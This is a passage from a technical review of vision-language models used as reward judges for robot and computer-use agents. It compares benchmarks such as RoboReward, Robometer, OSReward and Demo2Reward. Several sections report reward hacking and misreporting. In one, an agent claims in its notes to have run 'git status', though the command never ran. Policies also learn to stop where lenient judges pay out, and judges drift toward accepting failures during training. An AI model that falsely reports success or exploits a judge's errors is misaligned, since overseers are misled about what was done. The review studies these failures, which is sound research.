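The ranking of the models also changed from robot to robot. Gemini 3 Pro had the lowest error of all 22 models on one Berkeley dataset, at 0.395. On another, which used a different arm, its error was 1.394, compared with 0.408 for GPT-5 mini. A laboratory choosing a judge for one robot would learn more from a few dozen labelled videos of that robot than from the overall ranking.

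### Training a real arm on the scores

Lee and colleagues then trained a policy for a WidowX arm on two tasks not in the judge's training data: putting a toy monkey on a towel and pulling out a drawer. Training again used DSRL and lasted 6,000 steps, or at least 86 attempts. A person, RoboReward 8B or Gemini Robotics-ER 1.5 gave the reward at the end of each attempt. Gemini Robotics-ER 1.5 is a Gemini model that Google DeepMind trained on robot data to reason about physical scenes and estimate progress.

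| Source of the reward | Monkey on the towel | Drawer |
|---|---|---|
| None (the policy before training) | 5% | 10% |
| Human | 75% | 90% |
| RoboReward 8B | 50% | 80% |
| Gemini Robotics-ER 1.5 | 10% | 45% |

Each percentage comes from 20 trials. On the monkey task, the policy trained with RoboReward succeeded ten times, the one trained by a person fifteen times, and the one trained with Gemini twice. If two policies were equally good, a gap as large as the one between RoboReward and the person would arise by chance about one time in five, and a gap as large as the one between RoboReward and Gemini about one time in seventy. The trials also can't show how much the results would change if the training were repeated, and reinforcement learning results can vary a lot between runs.

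The Gemini model made both kinds of error. It gave 5 out of 5 to an attempt in which the gripper slid off to the side and the drawer stayed shut, and 2 out of 5 to one in which the drawer opened. When Lee and colleagues asked it to describe the failed attempt, it correctly listed the box, the handle and the cans behind them, but it also reported that the fingers closed around the handle and dragged the box, which the video doesn't clearly show. Its description of the successful attempt ended with the gripper in front of the handle. Both descriptions identified the scene correctly but misreported the event the score depended on.

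The judge with the lower benchmark error also trained the better policy on both tasks, as expected from the simulation study. With only two judges, this is a weak test of the correlation.

### Robometer: learning from failures that nobody scored

RoboReward dealt with the shortage of failures by creating artificial ones. In *ROBOMETER*, Liang, Korkmaz and colleagues (2026) wanted to use the real failures that robots produce in large numbers, but these are hard to label. In a successful demonstration, one can assume the task is half done halfway through the video. That rule doesn't work for a robot that picks up a marker, drops it and reaches for it again, and scoring every moment by hand is expensive. But it is easy to judge that such an attempt was worse than a successful one.

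Robometer builds on the 4-billion-parameter Qwen3-VL and takes an instruction with eight frames from each of two videos. Its training minimizes the sum of three losses,

L = L(progress) + L(success) + L(preference).

- The progress loss compares the model's estimate at each frame of the first video with the label from the halfway rule. Unscored failures have no such label, so this loss skips them.
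- The success loss trains the model to recognize, frame by frame, whether the task is finished.
- The preference loss, a negative logarithm as in RL-VLM-F, trains the model to choose the better of the two videos.

The model processes both videos together before choosing between them. A version that scored each video separately and used the Bradley-Terry formula to compare the scores was much worse at ranking rollouts.

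Some pairs show a success and a failure at the same task. In others, one video shows a different task from the one in the instruction and should be scored as no progress. The rest pair a demonstration with a copy in which part of the video runs backwards, so the robot appears to undo its work. The training set has just over one million videos of 21 kinds of robot and of people working in kitchens, and it includes RoboReward's training data. Training took about two days on four H200 chips.

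Liang and colleagues tested the judge on failed, suboptimal and successful attempts that they recorded in settings absent from the training data. They scored its ranking of the attempts with Kendall's τ, the share of pairs in the right order minus the share in the wrong order, which is 1 for a perfect ranking and 0 for guessing. The table shows what each part of the training added.

| Training | Correlation of progress with time in successful videos | Ranking (Kendall's τ) | Gap in final reward between success and failure |
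|---|---|---|---|
| Progress labels only | 0.93 | 0.31 | 0.08 |
| With preferences | 0.95 | 0.54 | 0.24 |
| With preferences and failed attempts | 0.94 | 0.64 | 0.32 |

The first column of results hardly changes. A judge whose score rises with elapsed time would do perfectly on it, so a test on successful videos alone would have missed the improvement. RoboReward 4B reached 0.50 in the ranking and RoboReward 8B reached 0.47. When Liang and colleagues trained Robometer on RoboReward's data only, it reached 0.55, so the extra losses account for some of its lead and the larger dataset for the rest. A network without Qwen's general pretraining scored 0.01 on the full dataset, so much of even a specialized judge's ability comes from general-purpose training.

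GPT-5 mini, which came second on RoboRewardBench, did poorly in these tests. It was asked which of two final images was better, as in RL-VLM-F, and agreed with the human labels in 55.5% of pairs that differed in quality. Robometer, which saw the videos, agreed in 82.5%. In a separate test on 100 rollouts, GPT-5 mini detected 20% of the failures, compared with 69% for RoboReward 4B and 77% for Robometer. GPT-5 mini raised no false alarms, while Robometer flagged 30% of the successes as failures. Liang and colleagues suspect that RoboRewardBench overrates large general models because it asks only for one of five scores at the end of an episode.

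### What policies learned from Robometer

In the main online experiment, a Franka arm had to take a bowl out of a tall dish rack and put it on the table. The judge supplied the reward and decided when an attempt had succeeded, so people only had to put the objects back. After 10,000 steps, or about 40 minutes, Robometer had raised the success rate from 20% to 85%. RoboReward 4B raised it to 55% over the same 20 evaluation trials.

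RoboReward reported 51 successes during this training, but 45 were false, often because the robot had handled the wrong object. Robometer reported 18 successes, all of them real. The policy still improved under RoboReward, which fits Rad and colleagues' result that a policy can learn from an inaccurate judge if the judge rewards successes more often than failures.

False positives did more harm in a two-stage task, where the robot had to put corn in a pot and then put the lid on. RoboReward often gave full marks when the corn had landed beside the pot, and the robot then moved on to the lid. The success rate stayed at 20% with RoboReward and rose to 70% with Robometer.

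Liang and colleagues also trained policies offline, from a fixed set of recordings without further practice. To train a policy to put bread in an oven, for example, they used 30 successful attempts and 45 failures. The robot, an SO-101 arm, did not appear in Robometer's training data. Across two tasks, policies trained with Robometer's rewards had an average success rate 2.4 times that of the best alternative, while those trained with RoboReward's did about as well as policies given a single reward at the end of each attempt.

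These comparisons somewhat favour Robometer, because RoboReward was designed to score finished episodes, and Liang and colleagues ran it on longer and longer parts of the video to get a reward for each moment. They also used the smaller RoboReward model, because it had ranked their test rollouts slightly better. Robometer has limits too. It can't detect contact forces or a loose grip until something visibly goes wrong, and it may miss kinds of failure that were rare in its training data.

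### Have general-purpose models caught up?

Google DeepMind released a successor to Lee and colleagues' weaker judge on 30 July 2026. According to its model card, Google DeepMind's *Gemini Robotics ER 2* (2026), it builds on Gemini 3.5 Flash with extra data on physical reasoning, and its intended uses include detecting success. Hansen and Xu (2026), in *Introducing Gemini Robotics ER 2*, report that it now judges success from raw video instead of still images, which helps it catch spills and slips along the way. It finds the moment of a key event, such as when to stop pouring, with 91.3% accuracy. It places frames in the correct one of five bands of progress 57.4% of the time, ahead of the other frontier models in the comparison, so its error on that test averages at least 0.43 bands. The announcement gives no score on RoboRewardBench and no results for policies trained on the model's judgments,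 so it doesn't show whether the failures on the monkey and drawer tasks would recur.

Newer benchmark entries come from *FLORA*, an NVIDIA paper (Leng, Man and colleagues, 2026). In October, the team tested several frontier models and its own specialized judge, Flora-Rewarder, fine-tuned from the 27-billion-parameter Qwen3.5. The table also includes the published results of RoboReward and Robometer.

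| Judge | Error on RoboRewardBench | Ranking of Robometer's test rollouts (Kendall's τ) |
|---|---|---|
| Flora-Rewarder | 0.400 | 0.72 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 0.554 | 0.82 |
| RoboReward 8B | 0.665 | 0.47 |
| Kimi K3 | 0.682 | 0.64 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0.780 | 0.64 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 0.833 | 0.63 |
| Qwen3.5 397B | 0.871 | 0.49 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 0.882 | 0.63 |
| Robometer | not reported | 0.64 |

In the ranking test, general-purpose models have caught up with the specialized judges of early 2026. Four of them match Robometer, and GPT-6 Astra is well ahead of every specialized judge, including the new Flora-Rewarder. On RoboRewardBench, Astra is the only general-purpose model that has passed RoboReward, and GPT-5.6 Sol did worse than GPT-5 mini did a year earlier. Flora-Rewarder beats Astra on this benchmark, mainly because it grades partly completed tasks better. For example, when a robot knocked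 a bottle over but left it on the table, Flora-Rewarder gave the correct score of 3, while Astra gave 1.

Scores from different papers are only roughly comparable, because the number of frames and the settings vary. In *Robo2Process* (2026), the two RoboReward models had errors of 1.089 and 0.996 on RoboArena before any further training, well above the 0.806 and 0.768 that Lee and colleagues published. The paper also found that, among 11 open models, those better at understanding the course of a manipulation task tended to have lower errors on RoboRewardBench, with a rank correlation of 0.818. This suggests that judging improves with a broader understanding of manipulation tasks, even if the newest model isn't always the best judge.

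Part of the remaining gap may be due to prompting. Memmel, Yin and colleagues (2026), in *D&A*, argue that a model which knows the instruction tends to see it fulfilled. When they told GPT-5.3 that a video showed a robot "unfolding the shirt", although the robot was folding it, the model wrote a program that rewarded any change between frames. Their method, Describe and Assess, splits the work into separate calls:

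1. One call lists the objects in the scene, whether or not they matter to the task.
2. Another describes what the robot does with them, without access to the instruction.
3. A last call reads the description and the instruction, states what success would look like, and scores each moment against that statement.

With this method, Gemini 3 Flash roughly matched RoboReward and Robometer across three benchmarks, although it had come twelfth in Lee and colleagues' comparison. With GPT-6 Astra, the method beat both of them and the other judges tested, which did not include Flora-Rewarder. *LLM-as-a-Verifier* (2026) similarly reports that its method let Qwen 3.6, an open 35-billion-parameter model with no robot-specific training, beat trained robot judges at choosing the better of two rollouts from RoboRewardBench.

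Memmel and colleagues also trained policies on real robots, one online and two from fixed recordings. They report gains in success rate of 95%, 15% and 45% over other reward models. In the offline tasks, which used a pair of robot arms, Robometer gave similar rewards to good and poor stretches of movement, so the policy had little guidance about which to imitate. These results are the strongest evidence so far that a well-prompted general model can replace a specialized judge. Across 28 models from four families, the same prompts also gave better results with more capable models, which supports the premise that judges improve without new reward engineering.

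Specialized judges still locate errors better and cost less. On 40 episodes of two-armed robots that people had labelled in half-second steps, Flora-Rewarder found 53.3% of the steps at which the robot failed. No general-purpose model found more than 11.7%, and Astra found none. However, Flora-Rewarder also marked about 11% of normal steps as failures. Leng and colleagues built both the test and Flora-Rewarder, which learned from the same kind of label. For captioning robot and human videos, their models cost an estimated $0.72 per hour of video, compared with $88.49 for Astra at its highest reasoning setting.

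## OSReward: judging agents that use computers

A computer-use agent looks at screenshots and responds with clicks, keystrokes and sometimes typed commands. It might have to find the cheapest direct flight on Friday, enter it in a calendar and email the details to a colleague. A program can check parts of this, for instance by reading the calendar's database. Hu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning in GUI Agents*, count such evidence among the reasons why graphical interfaces suit reinforcement learning. But someone has to write the check for each task, and many tasks, such as designing a logo, have too many acceptable results for a program to list. Most checks also need the live machine, so they can't be run on a stored recording.

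Programmed checks also make mistakes. *SeekJudge* (Wan, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) compared them with a judge built on OpenAI's coding agent Codex, using about 1,000 rollouts. The two disagreed on 71. A person who reviewed those rollouts without knowing which verdict came from which source agreed with the judge on 48.

### A thousand rollouts with human verdicts

*OSReward* (Sun, Cheng and colleagues, July 2026) tested 27 VLMs as judges of 1,019 rollouts from web browsers, Android phones, and Ubuntu and Windows computers. Annotators wrote about 1,500 tasks, and about 800 passed a check by their colleagues. Agents built on Claude, Gemini, Kimi and Qwen models then attempted the tasks that passed.

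Three annotators judged each rollout independently. They agreed unanimously on 75%, and senior reviewers settled or discarded the rest. A correct answer counted as a failure if the agent supplied it from memory instead of finding it on the machine. The final set has 440 successes and 579 failures. In the first round, any two annotators agreed 83% of the time. If their errors were independent, a single annotator was right about 91% of the time, which is a useful standard for the models.

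Each judge received the task, the agent's written thoughts and actions, and the last five screenshots, then answered "success" or "fail". Sun and colleagues also selected a hard subset of 284 rollouts, mostly ones the annotators had disagreed on. After a further review, the subset contained 86 successes and 198 failures.

### Accuracy and leniency

Claude Opus 4.8 scored highest, with 89.7%, just ahead of GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.6 at 89.5%. Sun and colleagues treat about 90% as the working minimum for training. On the hard subset, Opus 4.8 scored only 69.7%. A judge that always answered "fail" would get the same score, because 198 of the subset's 284 rollouts are failures.

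Balanced accuracy, the average of the accuracy on successes and on failures, separates the two. The judge that always answers "fail" gets 50%, while Opus 4.8 gets 69.7% because it accepts 69.8% of the successes and rejects 69.7% of the failures. Doubling balanced accuracy and subtracting one gives J, the true-positive rate minus the false-positive rate. In Rad and colleagues' theory, J determines the direction of learning. For Opus 4.8, it is 0.80 on the full set and 0.39 on the hard subset.

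The table compares older and newer models from four developers. All columns except the first concern the hard subset.

| Judge | Balanced accuracy, full set | Accuracy | Successes accepted | Failures rejected | Balanced accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 82.9% | 39.4% | 90.7% | 17.2% | 53.9% |
| GPT-5 | 87.4% | 58.1% | 43.0% | 64.6% | 53.8% |
| GPT-5.2 | 82.6% | 63.0% | 30.2% | 77.3% | 53.8% |
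| GPT-5.4 | 87.1% | 63.0% | 62.8% | 63.1% | 63.0% |
| GPT-5.5 | 89.8% | 67.3% | 66.3% | 67.7% | 67.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 84.8% | 48.9% | 90.7% | 30.8% | 60.8% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 88.8% | 59.5% | 81.4% | 50.0% | 65.7% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 90.2% | 67.3% | 72.1% | 65.2% | 68.6% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 90.0% | 69.7% | 69.8% | 69.7% | 69.7% |
| Qwen3-VL 235B | 77.0% | 31.4% | 97.7% | 2.5% | 50.1% |
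| Qwen3.5 397B | 86.9% | 58.5% | 91.9% | 43.9% | 67.9% |

Between GPT-4o and GPT-5.2, accuracy on the hard subset rose by almost 24 points, while balanced accuracy, which counts successes and failures equally, stayed the same. The newer model was much stricter, which raises accuracy when 70% of the rollouts are failures, but it was no better at telling the hard failures from the hard successes. The next two versions were better at this, and balanced accuracy rose by 13 points between GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.5, which OpenAI released about four months apart. Gemini Flash's accuracy rose by 11 points, and its balanced accuracy rose by about half as much.

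The hard subset has only 86 successes, so each balanced accuracy has a standard error of about three points. GPT-5.5, the two Claude models and the open-weight Qwen3.5 397B are therefore practically tied on balanced accuracy, although Qwen's raw accuracy is about nine points below GPT-5.5's. Qwen accepts far more of both the successes and the failures. These results support the expectation that judges improve as models do, but a laboratory that looked only at raw accuracy could mistake a stricter judge for a better one.

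Judges were worse at grading how well an agent had done a task it completed. GPT-5.5 had the best balanced score for rating efficiency and unwanted side effects, at 63.5%, while giving every rollout the same rating would score 50%. The judges were somewhat better at ranking rollouts than at scoring them.

### Unfinished tasks that look finished

Every judge's most common mistake was accepting a task that the agent had not completed, which made up two-thirds of all errors. Wrong acceptances of all kinds outnumbered wrong rejections three to one, and two to one among the strongest judges. The benchmark contains only 1.3 failures for every success, so its composition explains little of this imbalance. In one wrongly accepted rollout, the agent had to run "git status". It wrote in its notes that it had done this step, but the command never appeared in the terminal.

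Sun and colleagues looked for the cause by changing what the judges received.

| Change | Average effect on accuracy | Verdicts that flipped |
|---|---|---|
| Remove the agent's thoughts and actions | −7.2 points | 22.7% |
| Remove only its thoughts | −1.8 points | 11.6% |
| Choose different screenshots, or remove the mark showing where the agent clicked | Less than half a point | 5–7% |
| Ask the same question again, with random sampling | Little change | 6–9% |

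Changing the screenshots flipped no more verdicts than asking the judge twice, while removing the text flipped about three times as many. Sun and colleagues conclude that judges rely more on the agent's account than on the screen, so a confident but false claim of success can mislead them.

The experiment is stronger evidence that judges rely on text than that the text makes them lenient. Judges became less accurate without the text, so much of it is good evidence, such as the record of what the agent typed, which can't be recovered from five final screenshots. Every version also included at least one screenshot, so the experiment compares different selections of images and doesn't measure how judges would do without any. A more direct test of the text's effect on leniency would keep the actions and screenshots fixed and change only the agent's closing claim.

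Judges can also be lenient when there is no false claim to mislead them. *AgentHorizon* (Lù, Vattikonda and colleagues, 2026) tested judges on recordings of people, which contain screenshots and actions but no commentary. Annotators wrote pairs of similar tasks and recorded themselves doing both. Swapping the instructions within each pair then produced failures that looked like competent work. In one example, the instruction asked for a triangle in a logo, but the recording showed someone drawing a pentagon, then colouring and exporting it correctly. On the harder part of the benchmark, the open model Qwen 3.6 35B accepted 95% of the recordings with their original instructions and 56% of those with swapped instructions. Since the recordings contained no false claims, the model must have overlooked a requirement or failed to find the evidence.

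More screenshots don't necessarily help a judge find the evidence. Wan and colleagues took 123 rollouts whose outcome could be determined from a single screenshot, and showed the judge that screenshot along with others from the same rollout. As they added more screenshots, the precision of a judge based on Qwen3-VL 8B fell from 56% to 45%, meaning that a larger share of the rollouts it accepted were failures. Adding meaningless images that took up the same amount of input did not have this effect.

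A judge can instead use tools to search the recording. On the harder part of AgentHorizon, GPT-5.5's balanced accuracy was 68.6% when it received everything at once and 80.9%, the best result, when it searched the recording through Codex. But Qwen 3.6 27B's accuracy fell from 77.6% to 70.4% when it used tools. GPT-5.5 was well balanced on OSReward but too strict on this part of AgentHorizon, where it rejected 28% of the correct pairs even with tools. A judge's leniency therefore depends on the rollouts and the setup as well as on the model.

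Two systems from October 2026, both named VeriCUA, go further. *VeriCUA: Verification as Agentic Exploration* makes tens of tool calls per rollout and abstains when a recording holds no evidence for a requirement. It costs about ten times as much as a judge that makes one call. *VeriCUA: Learning Proactive Verification* trains a judge to decide when to probe the environment before giving its verdict.

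The newest models in these comparisons are GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8, from April and May 2026. Neither OSReward nor AgentHorizon includes results for GPT-6 Astra, which scored highest among general-purpose models on both robot benchmarks.

### More thinking, more votes and the price of both

Sun and colleagues also tried to get better verdicts from the same models. Longer reasoning raised accuracy by 2.8 points for the small Qwen3-VL 8B but by only 0.4 points for Claude Opus 4.6. Raising GPT-5.5's reasoning effort from medium to very high added 1.4 points and brought it to 90.4%, slightly above the best score in the main comparison.

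A majority vote of the three best judges beat the best single judge by about one point, at several times the cost. If three judges were each right 89.5% of the time and their errors were independent, a majority would be right 97% of the time. The judges did much worse than this because they tended to misjudge the same rollouts. Models from different companies agreed with each other almost as much as models from the same company did.

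Sun and colleagues also found that at least one judge in the pool gave the right verdict in 99% of cases. They conclude that the right verdict is nearly always available, but a vote can't identify it. However, with only two possible verdicts, a judge that always accepts and one that always rejects would together score 100% on this measure while providing no information. The pool includes some models that accept almost everything and others that are fairly strict, so a high figure was likely even if their verdicts on the hardest cases were no better than guesses.

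Reliable verdicts are also expensive. Judging the full benchmark once with Claude Opus 4.8 cost $86 by one of the paper's estimates and about $100 by another. GPT-5.5 cost $45. Sun and colleagues describe a modest training run with 200 updates, each using 16 tasks and 16 attempts per task. The 51,200 verdicts would cost about $4,000 with Opus 4.8 or $2,300 with GPT-5.5.

### OS-Shepherd: learning from judges that agree

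Sun and colleagues' cheaper alternative is OS-Shepherd, a pair of open judges with 9 and 35 billion parameters. With the smaller one, the same training run would cost about $68. To make the training data, they collected 321,631 verdicts from strong judges on new rollouts and public datasets. They kept only the rollouts, about 85%, on which the verdicts were nearly unanimous and none of the strongest judges dissented. They then trained the two models to reproduce the agreed verdict and a written explanation, usually Gemini 3.1 Pro's.

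As with RoboJev's labels, this filter can't remove mistakes that the judges share. Suppose three judges each accept a third of the hard failures. If their errors were independent, all three would accept the same failure in about 4% of cases. If they all accepted the same third, that entire third would enter the training data as unanimous successes. The voting results suggest that the real judges are closer to the second case.

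A second stage of training used reinforcement learning on about 3,100 rollouts, mostly false successes that the student misjudged at first but sometimes judged correctly in repeated attempts. The labels again came from agreement among the strong judges, so this stage could teach the student about false successes that those judges had recognized, but not about those they had all missed.

The results on the hard subset fit this explanation.

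| Judge | Accuracy | Successes accepted | Failures rejected | Balanced accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5 9B, before training | 39.4% | 97.7% | 14.1% | 55.9% |
| OS-Shepherd 9B | 60.2% | 66.3% | 57.6% | 61.9% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 61.6% | 61.6% | 61.6% | 61.6% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 69.7% | 69.8% | 69.7% | 69.7% |

Training removed most of the small model's extreme leniency. Accuracy rose by 21 points, but balanced accuracy rose by only 6, so much of the gain came from greater strictness. Balanced accuracy rose somewhat more on the full set, from 79.4% to 86.3%. Sun and colleagues found that the reinforcement learning stage changed which errors the model made more than how many. The trained model ended up level with Gemini 3.1 Pro, the judge it had mostly imitated, and still accepted 42% of the hard failures.

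Wan and colleagues tested OS-Shepherd 9B independently on 278 difficult rollouts with human labels. Of the rollouts it accepted, 74% were successes, and it found 63% of all successes. Its F1 score, which combines these two figures, was 68.4, compared with 68.5 for an existing judging method that uses GPT-5 mini and 82.2 for a human expert who had not helped with the labels. OS-Shepherd therefore offers judging of roughly GPT-5 mini's quality at low cost, but neither test shows that agreement between judges removes the errors they share. People could check this by relabelling a few hundred of the rollouts that the judges unanimously labelled successes.

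### WindowsWorld: a judge with written criteria

*WindowsWorld* (Li, Li and colleagues, April 2026) reports much closer agreement between a VLM judge and people. The benchmark has 181 office tasks, most of which involve several applications. Each task has a written description of the finished state, and the feasible tasks also have checkpoints, about five on average. "The photo is resized to square" is one checkpoint for a task that involves cropping an image and emailing it. The judge, Qwen3-VL-Plus, decides whether the rollout satisfied each statement.

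On 100 tasks, the team compared its verdicts with the consensus of two annotators, using Cohen's kappa:

κ = (observed agreement − agreement expected by chance) ÷ (1 − agreement expected by chance).

WindowsWorld's judge had a kappa of 0.87 on the 518 checkpoints and 0.83 (95% interval 0.67 to 0.95) on the final verdicts. The rates published for OSReward imply a kappa of about 0.79 for Claude Opus 4.8, which lies within that interval, so WindowsWorld's judge may be no better than the best judges on OSReward. Surprisingly, Qwen3-VL 235B, from the same series as WindowsWorld's judge, reached only about 0.50 on OSReward.

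The written criteria may account for much of this difference. A judge asked whether the agent completed the whole task must first work out what the task requires, and may rely on the agent's own summary. A specific criterion, such as whether the photo is square, removes that step. The rollouts were probably easier to judge as well. The best agent completed only about 20% of the WindowsWorld tasks, and in the multi-application tasks, between 23% and 39% of rollouts failed at the first checkpoint. It is easier to detect that an agent never opened the right file than that it got one total wrong in a fully formatted report. No experiment varied the criteria while keeping the rollouts the same, so the size of each effect is unknown.

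The remaining errors resemble those on OSReward. The judge sometimes accepted an action that looked successful in the history when another window hid the actual result. People also had to review every checkpoint, which Li and colleagues acknowledge makes the method hard to scale for reinforcement learning.

### Correcting the reward for known error rates

Another approach accepts that the judge makes errors and adjusts the reward for them. Sumyk and Kosovan (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning for Computer-Use Agents with Autonomous Evaluation*, used Qwen2-VL 7B as the judge and gave it only the task and the final screenshot. They first measured its false-positive rate, e₋, and false-negative rate, e₊, on separate tasks with known outcomes. If r is 1 for a real success and 0 for a failure, the judge's average verdict is

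e₋ + (1 − e₊ − e₋) × r.

Solving for r gives the corrected reward for a verdict v of 1 or 0:

corrected reward = (v − e₋) ÷ (1 − e₊ − e₋).

The denominator is again J, which must be positive. For the judge in the mug-and-drawer example, with e₋ = 0.20 and e₊ = 0.05, the reward is 0.80 ÷ 0.75 = 1.07 for an acceptance and −0.20 ÷ 0.75 = −0.27 for a rejection. Real successes then receive an average reward of 1 and failures an average of 0, whatever the policy's success rate.

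Sumyk and Kosovan trained UI-TARS, an open computer-use agent, with and without the correction. The table shows success rates for agents trained separately for each operating system.

| Reward | macOS | Windows | Linux |
|---|---|---|---|
| No further training | 8.4% | 33.1% | 28.3% |
| Judge's raw verdicts | 14.9% | 35.7% | 41.8% |
| Corrected verdicts | 20.3% | 44.2% | 43.2% |

The correction added 5.1 points on average to the gain from raw verdicts, but it added less than two points when one agent trained for all three systems.

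It is unclear why the correction helped at all. Within one operating system, it shifts and scales every reward by the same amounts, so accepted rollouts still receive one value and rejected rollouts a lower one. Sumyk and Kosovan note that such a change makes no difference on average to this kind of training, though it can affect stability in practice. The negative reward for rejected rollouts or the larger gap between the two values may have suited the training settings. Chance may also have contributed, since Sumyk and Kosovan report one success rate per setup and no spread between training runs.

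The correction also can't identify which verdicts are wrong, so a failed rollout that the judge always marks as successful still receives the full 1.07. The measured rates must also remain valid as the agent changes, which Sumyk and Kosovan list as a limitation.

Wan and colleagues trained agents on the verdicts of an existing judge, CUAJudge, and checked the same rollouts with programmed rules. At the start, CUAJudge accepted 7.4 percentage points fewer rollouts than the rules did, so error rates measured then would have made it look, if anything, too strict. After 75 training steps, it accepted 17.7 points more. Its acceptance rate had risen by 30.1 points, while the share passing the rules had risen by only 5.1. The rules make mistakes too, but probably not enough to explain the 25-point difference between these increases.

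Their own judge, SeekJudge, drifted much less. Its acceptance rate rose by 13.7 points, while the rule-based rate rose by 9.5. SeekJudge uses a 9-billion-parameter model that summarizes every step and then examines selected screenshots one at a time. Across two agents and three types of task, policies trained on its rewards had a success rate on held-out tasks 3.3 points higher than policies trained on the programmed rules, with a standard error of 1.15 points. However, there were few held-out tasks, at most 24 of each type, and Wan and colleagues had tuned the judge's final scoring step on about 1,000 rollouts labelled by those rules. In the one setting where they replaced that step with a version tuned on other data, the advantage over the rules was 6.1 points.

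## Demo2Reward: correcting a judge before training

Sumyk and Kosovan's correction rescales the reward but doesn't change the judge's verdicts. Developers can also use a few recordings with known outcomes to change the verdicts before training starts, either by rewording the judge's instruction or by raising the confidence required for a verdict of success.

### More reward and no success

Gumbsch, Barcellona and colleagues (2026), in *From Demonstrations to Rewards*, first trained a policy with an off-the-shelf judge, Qwen3-VL 8B. The robot had to pick up a nut and place it on a peg, a task from MetaWorld, which is a collection of simulated tabletop tasks for a robot arm. At every step, the judge reviewed the attempt so far and gave a reward of 1 if it judged the task complete and 0 otherwise. Over five training runs, the policy received more and more reward but never placed the nut on the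 peg. The judge often declared success too early, for example while the robot was still picking up the nut.

The judge did poorly on clips from successful demonstrations. It accepted 5.3% of the clips in which the nut was not yet on the peg, but only 0.6% of those in which it was. J, the true-positive rate minus the false-positive rate, was therefore about −0.05, and in Rad and colleagues' theory a negative J makes the policy worse. The judge's error rates may have been different on the policy's own attempts, but a judge that accepts unfinished work more often than finished work would explain the result.

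### Searching for a better instruction

Their method, Demo2Reward, leaves the judge's weights alone and searches for a better instruction:

1. People or a scripted controller provide a few successful demonstrations, three for each simulated task and ten for the real robot, with a label showing when the task is complete.
2. A program cuts each demonstration into clips that all start at the beginning and end one step later each time. A demonstration of 100 steps gives 100 clips. Clips that end before the task is complete count as failures, and the rest count as successes.
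3. A second VLM, the meta-critic, receives the current instruction, its error rates, a labelled demonstration and five examples that the judge got wrong. It then writes a new instruction.
4. The judge applies the new instruction to the clips. If the score improves, the new instruction replaces the old one.

Each search repeats the last two steps 100 times. The score is

TNR + 0.01 × TPR,

where TNR, the true-negative rate, is the share of failures that the judge rejects, and TPR, the true-positive rate, is the share of successes that it accepts. A perfect judge scores 1.01. Going from accepting no successes to accepting all of them adds only 0.01, as much as rejecting one more failure in a hundred. Gumbsch and colleagues chose this lopsided weighting because false positives can lead a policy away from the task, as they did in Montezuma's Revenge.

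Because of this weighting, the search rarely moves on once it finds an instruction that makes the judge always answer "no". That instruction scores exactly 1, while a useful instruction that accepts 90% of successes and 1% of failures scores 0.99 + 0.009 = 0.999. To score above 1, an instruction's false-positive rate must be less than a hundredth of its true-positive rate. For instance, an instruction that accepts half of the successes must accept fewer than one in 200 failures.

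Gumbsch and colleagues ran ten searches per task from different starting points, five with Qwen3-VL 8B as the meta-critic and five with the 32B version, and kept the best instruction. Any one search could still get stuck, but only one of the ten had to find an instruction that rejects every failure and accepts at least one success, because such an instruction scores above 1.

The table shows the judge's verdicts on the demonstration clips before and after the search. The last two tasks come from RoboMimic.

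| Task | Successes accepted | Failures accepted | J |
|---|---|---|---|
| Placing a nut on a peg | 0.6% → 14.9% | 5.3% → 0% | −0.05 → 0.15 |
| Pulling a box with a stick | 0% → 41.3% | 0% → 0% | 0 → 0.41 |
| Putting a can in its container | 100% → 68.8% | 26.1% → 0% | 0.74 → 0.69 |
| Fitting a square nut on a peg | 33.3% → 6.7% | 1.4% → 0% | 0.32 → 0.07 |

In the stick task, the original instruction made the judge answer "no" to everything, and the search found an instruction that fixed this. In the two RoboMimic tasks, J fell, which should slow learning according to Rad and colleagues' theory, but the policies improved. A likely reason is that the original false positives were systematic. The judge tended to accept the can task as soon as the robot picked up the can, and a policy can learn to stop there. The new instruction requires the can to be in a compartment, with the gripper motionless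 and no longer touching it, so picking up the can isn't enough to earn a reward.

### Policies trained with the new instructions

In the main experiments, the judge saw five frames of each attempt and gave one verdict at the end. Most policies learned with IBRL, an algorithm that first trains a policy to imitate the demonstrations. During practice, a second policy learns from the reward, and IBRL takes whichever policy's action it estimates to be more valuable.

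On four MetaWorld tasks, with ten training runs per method, Demo2Reward did better than every other VLM-based reward in the comparison. It raised success rates by up to 40% and nearly matched the ground-truth reward at pushing a mug under a coffee machine. Even policies trained on the ground-truth reward peaked at about 60% to 80% success. Training with the original instructions or with GVL, which prompts a VLM to estimate how complete the task is in each of several shuffled frames, produced some successes.

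Neither RoboReward nor RoboCLIP produced useful policies. RoboCLIP compares an attempt with a demonstration by the similarity of their vectors. RoboReward's failure is surprising given its results on a real WidowX arm. Gumbsch and colleagues tried using its scores unchanged, rescaled, and converted to yes or no, but none of these worked consistently. They suspect that a judge trained on real robots transfers poorly to this simulator.

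Demo2Reward also beat the original instructions on both RoboMimic tasks. On a real Franka arm that had to put a lid on a pot, it matched a hand-written reward. After about 100 attempts, its success rate was 20% higher than the original instruction's. Each of these results averages three training runs. The hand-written reward checked the position of the gripper, so the comparison doesn't directly measure how often the lid covered the pot.

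Simpler fixes didn't help. On two MetaWorld tasks, policies did worse when the judge also generated an explanation of its verdict, and when it was given a demonstration as an example, the full video, or only the last frame. Replacing the 8-billion-parameter judge with the 32-billion-parameter one didn't substantially improve results and sometimes made them worse. For this judge and these tasks, a better description of success helped more than a larger model.

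### VLAW's threshold

*VLAW* made its judge stricter by requiring a probability of "yes" above 0.8, without changing the question. Its robot policy generated some of its rollouts in a world model, a video generator that predicts what the cameras would show after each action. The judge, a fine-tuned Qwen3-VL 4B, selected the successful imagined rollouts, and the policy trained to imitate them together with successful real ones. The table compares this threshold with the judge's direct answer on the 40 hand-labelled rollouts.

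| True outcome | Direct answer: success | Direct answer: failure | Above 0.8: success | Above 0.8: failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Success (22) | 15 | 7 | 10 | 12 |
| Failure (18) | 8 | 10 | 2 | 16 |

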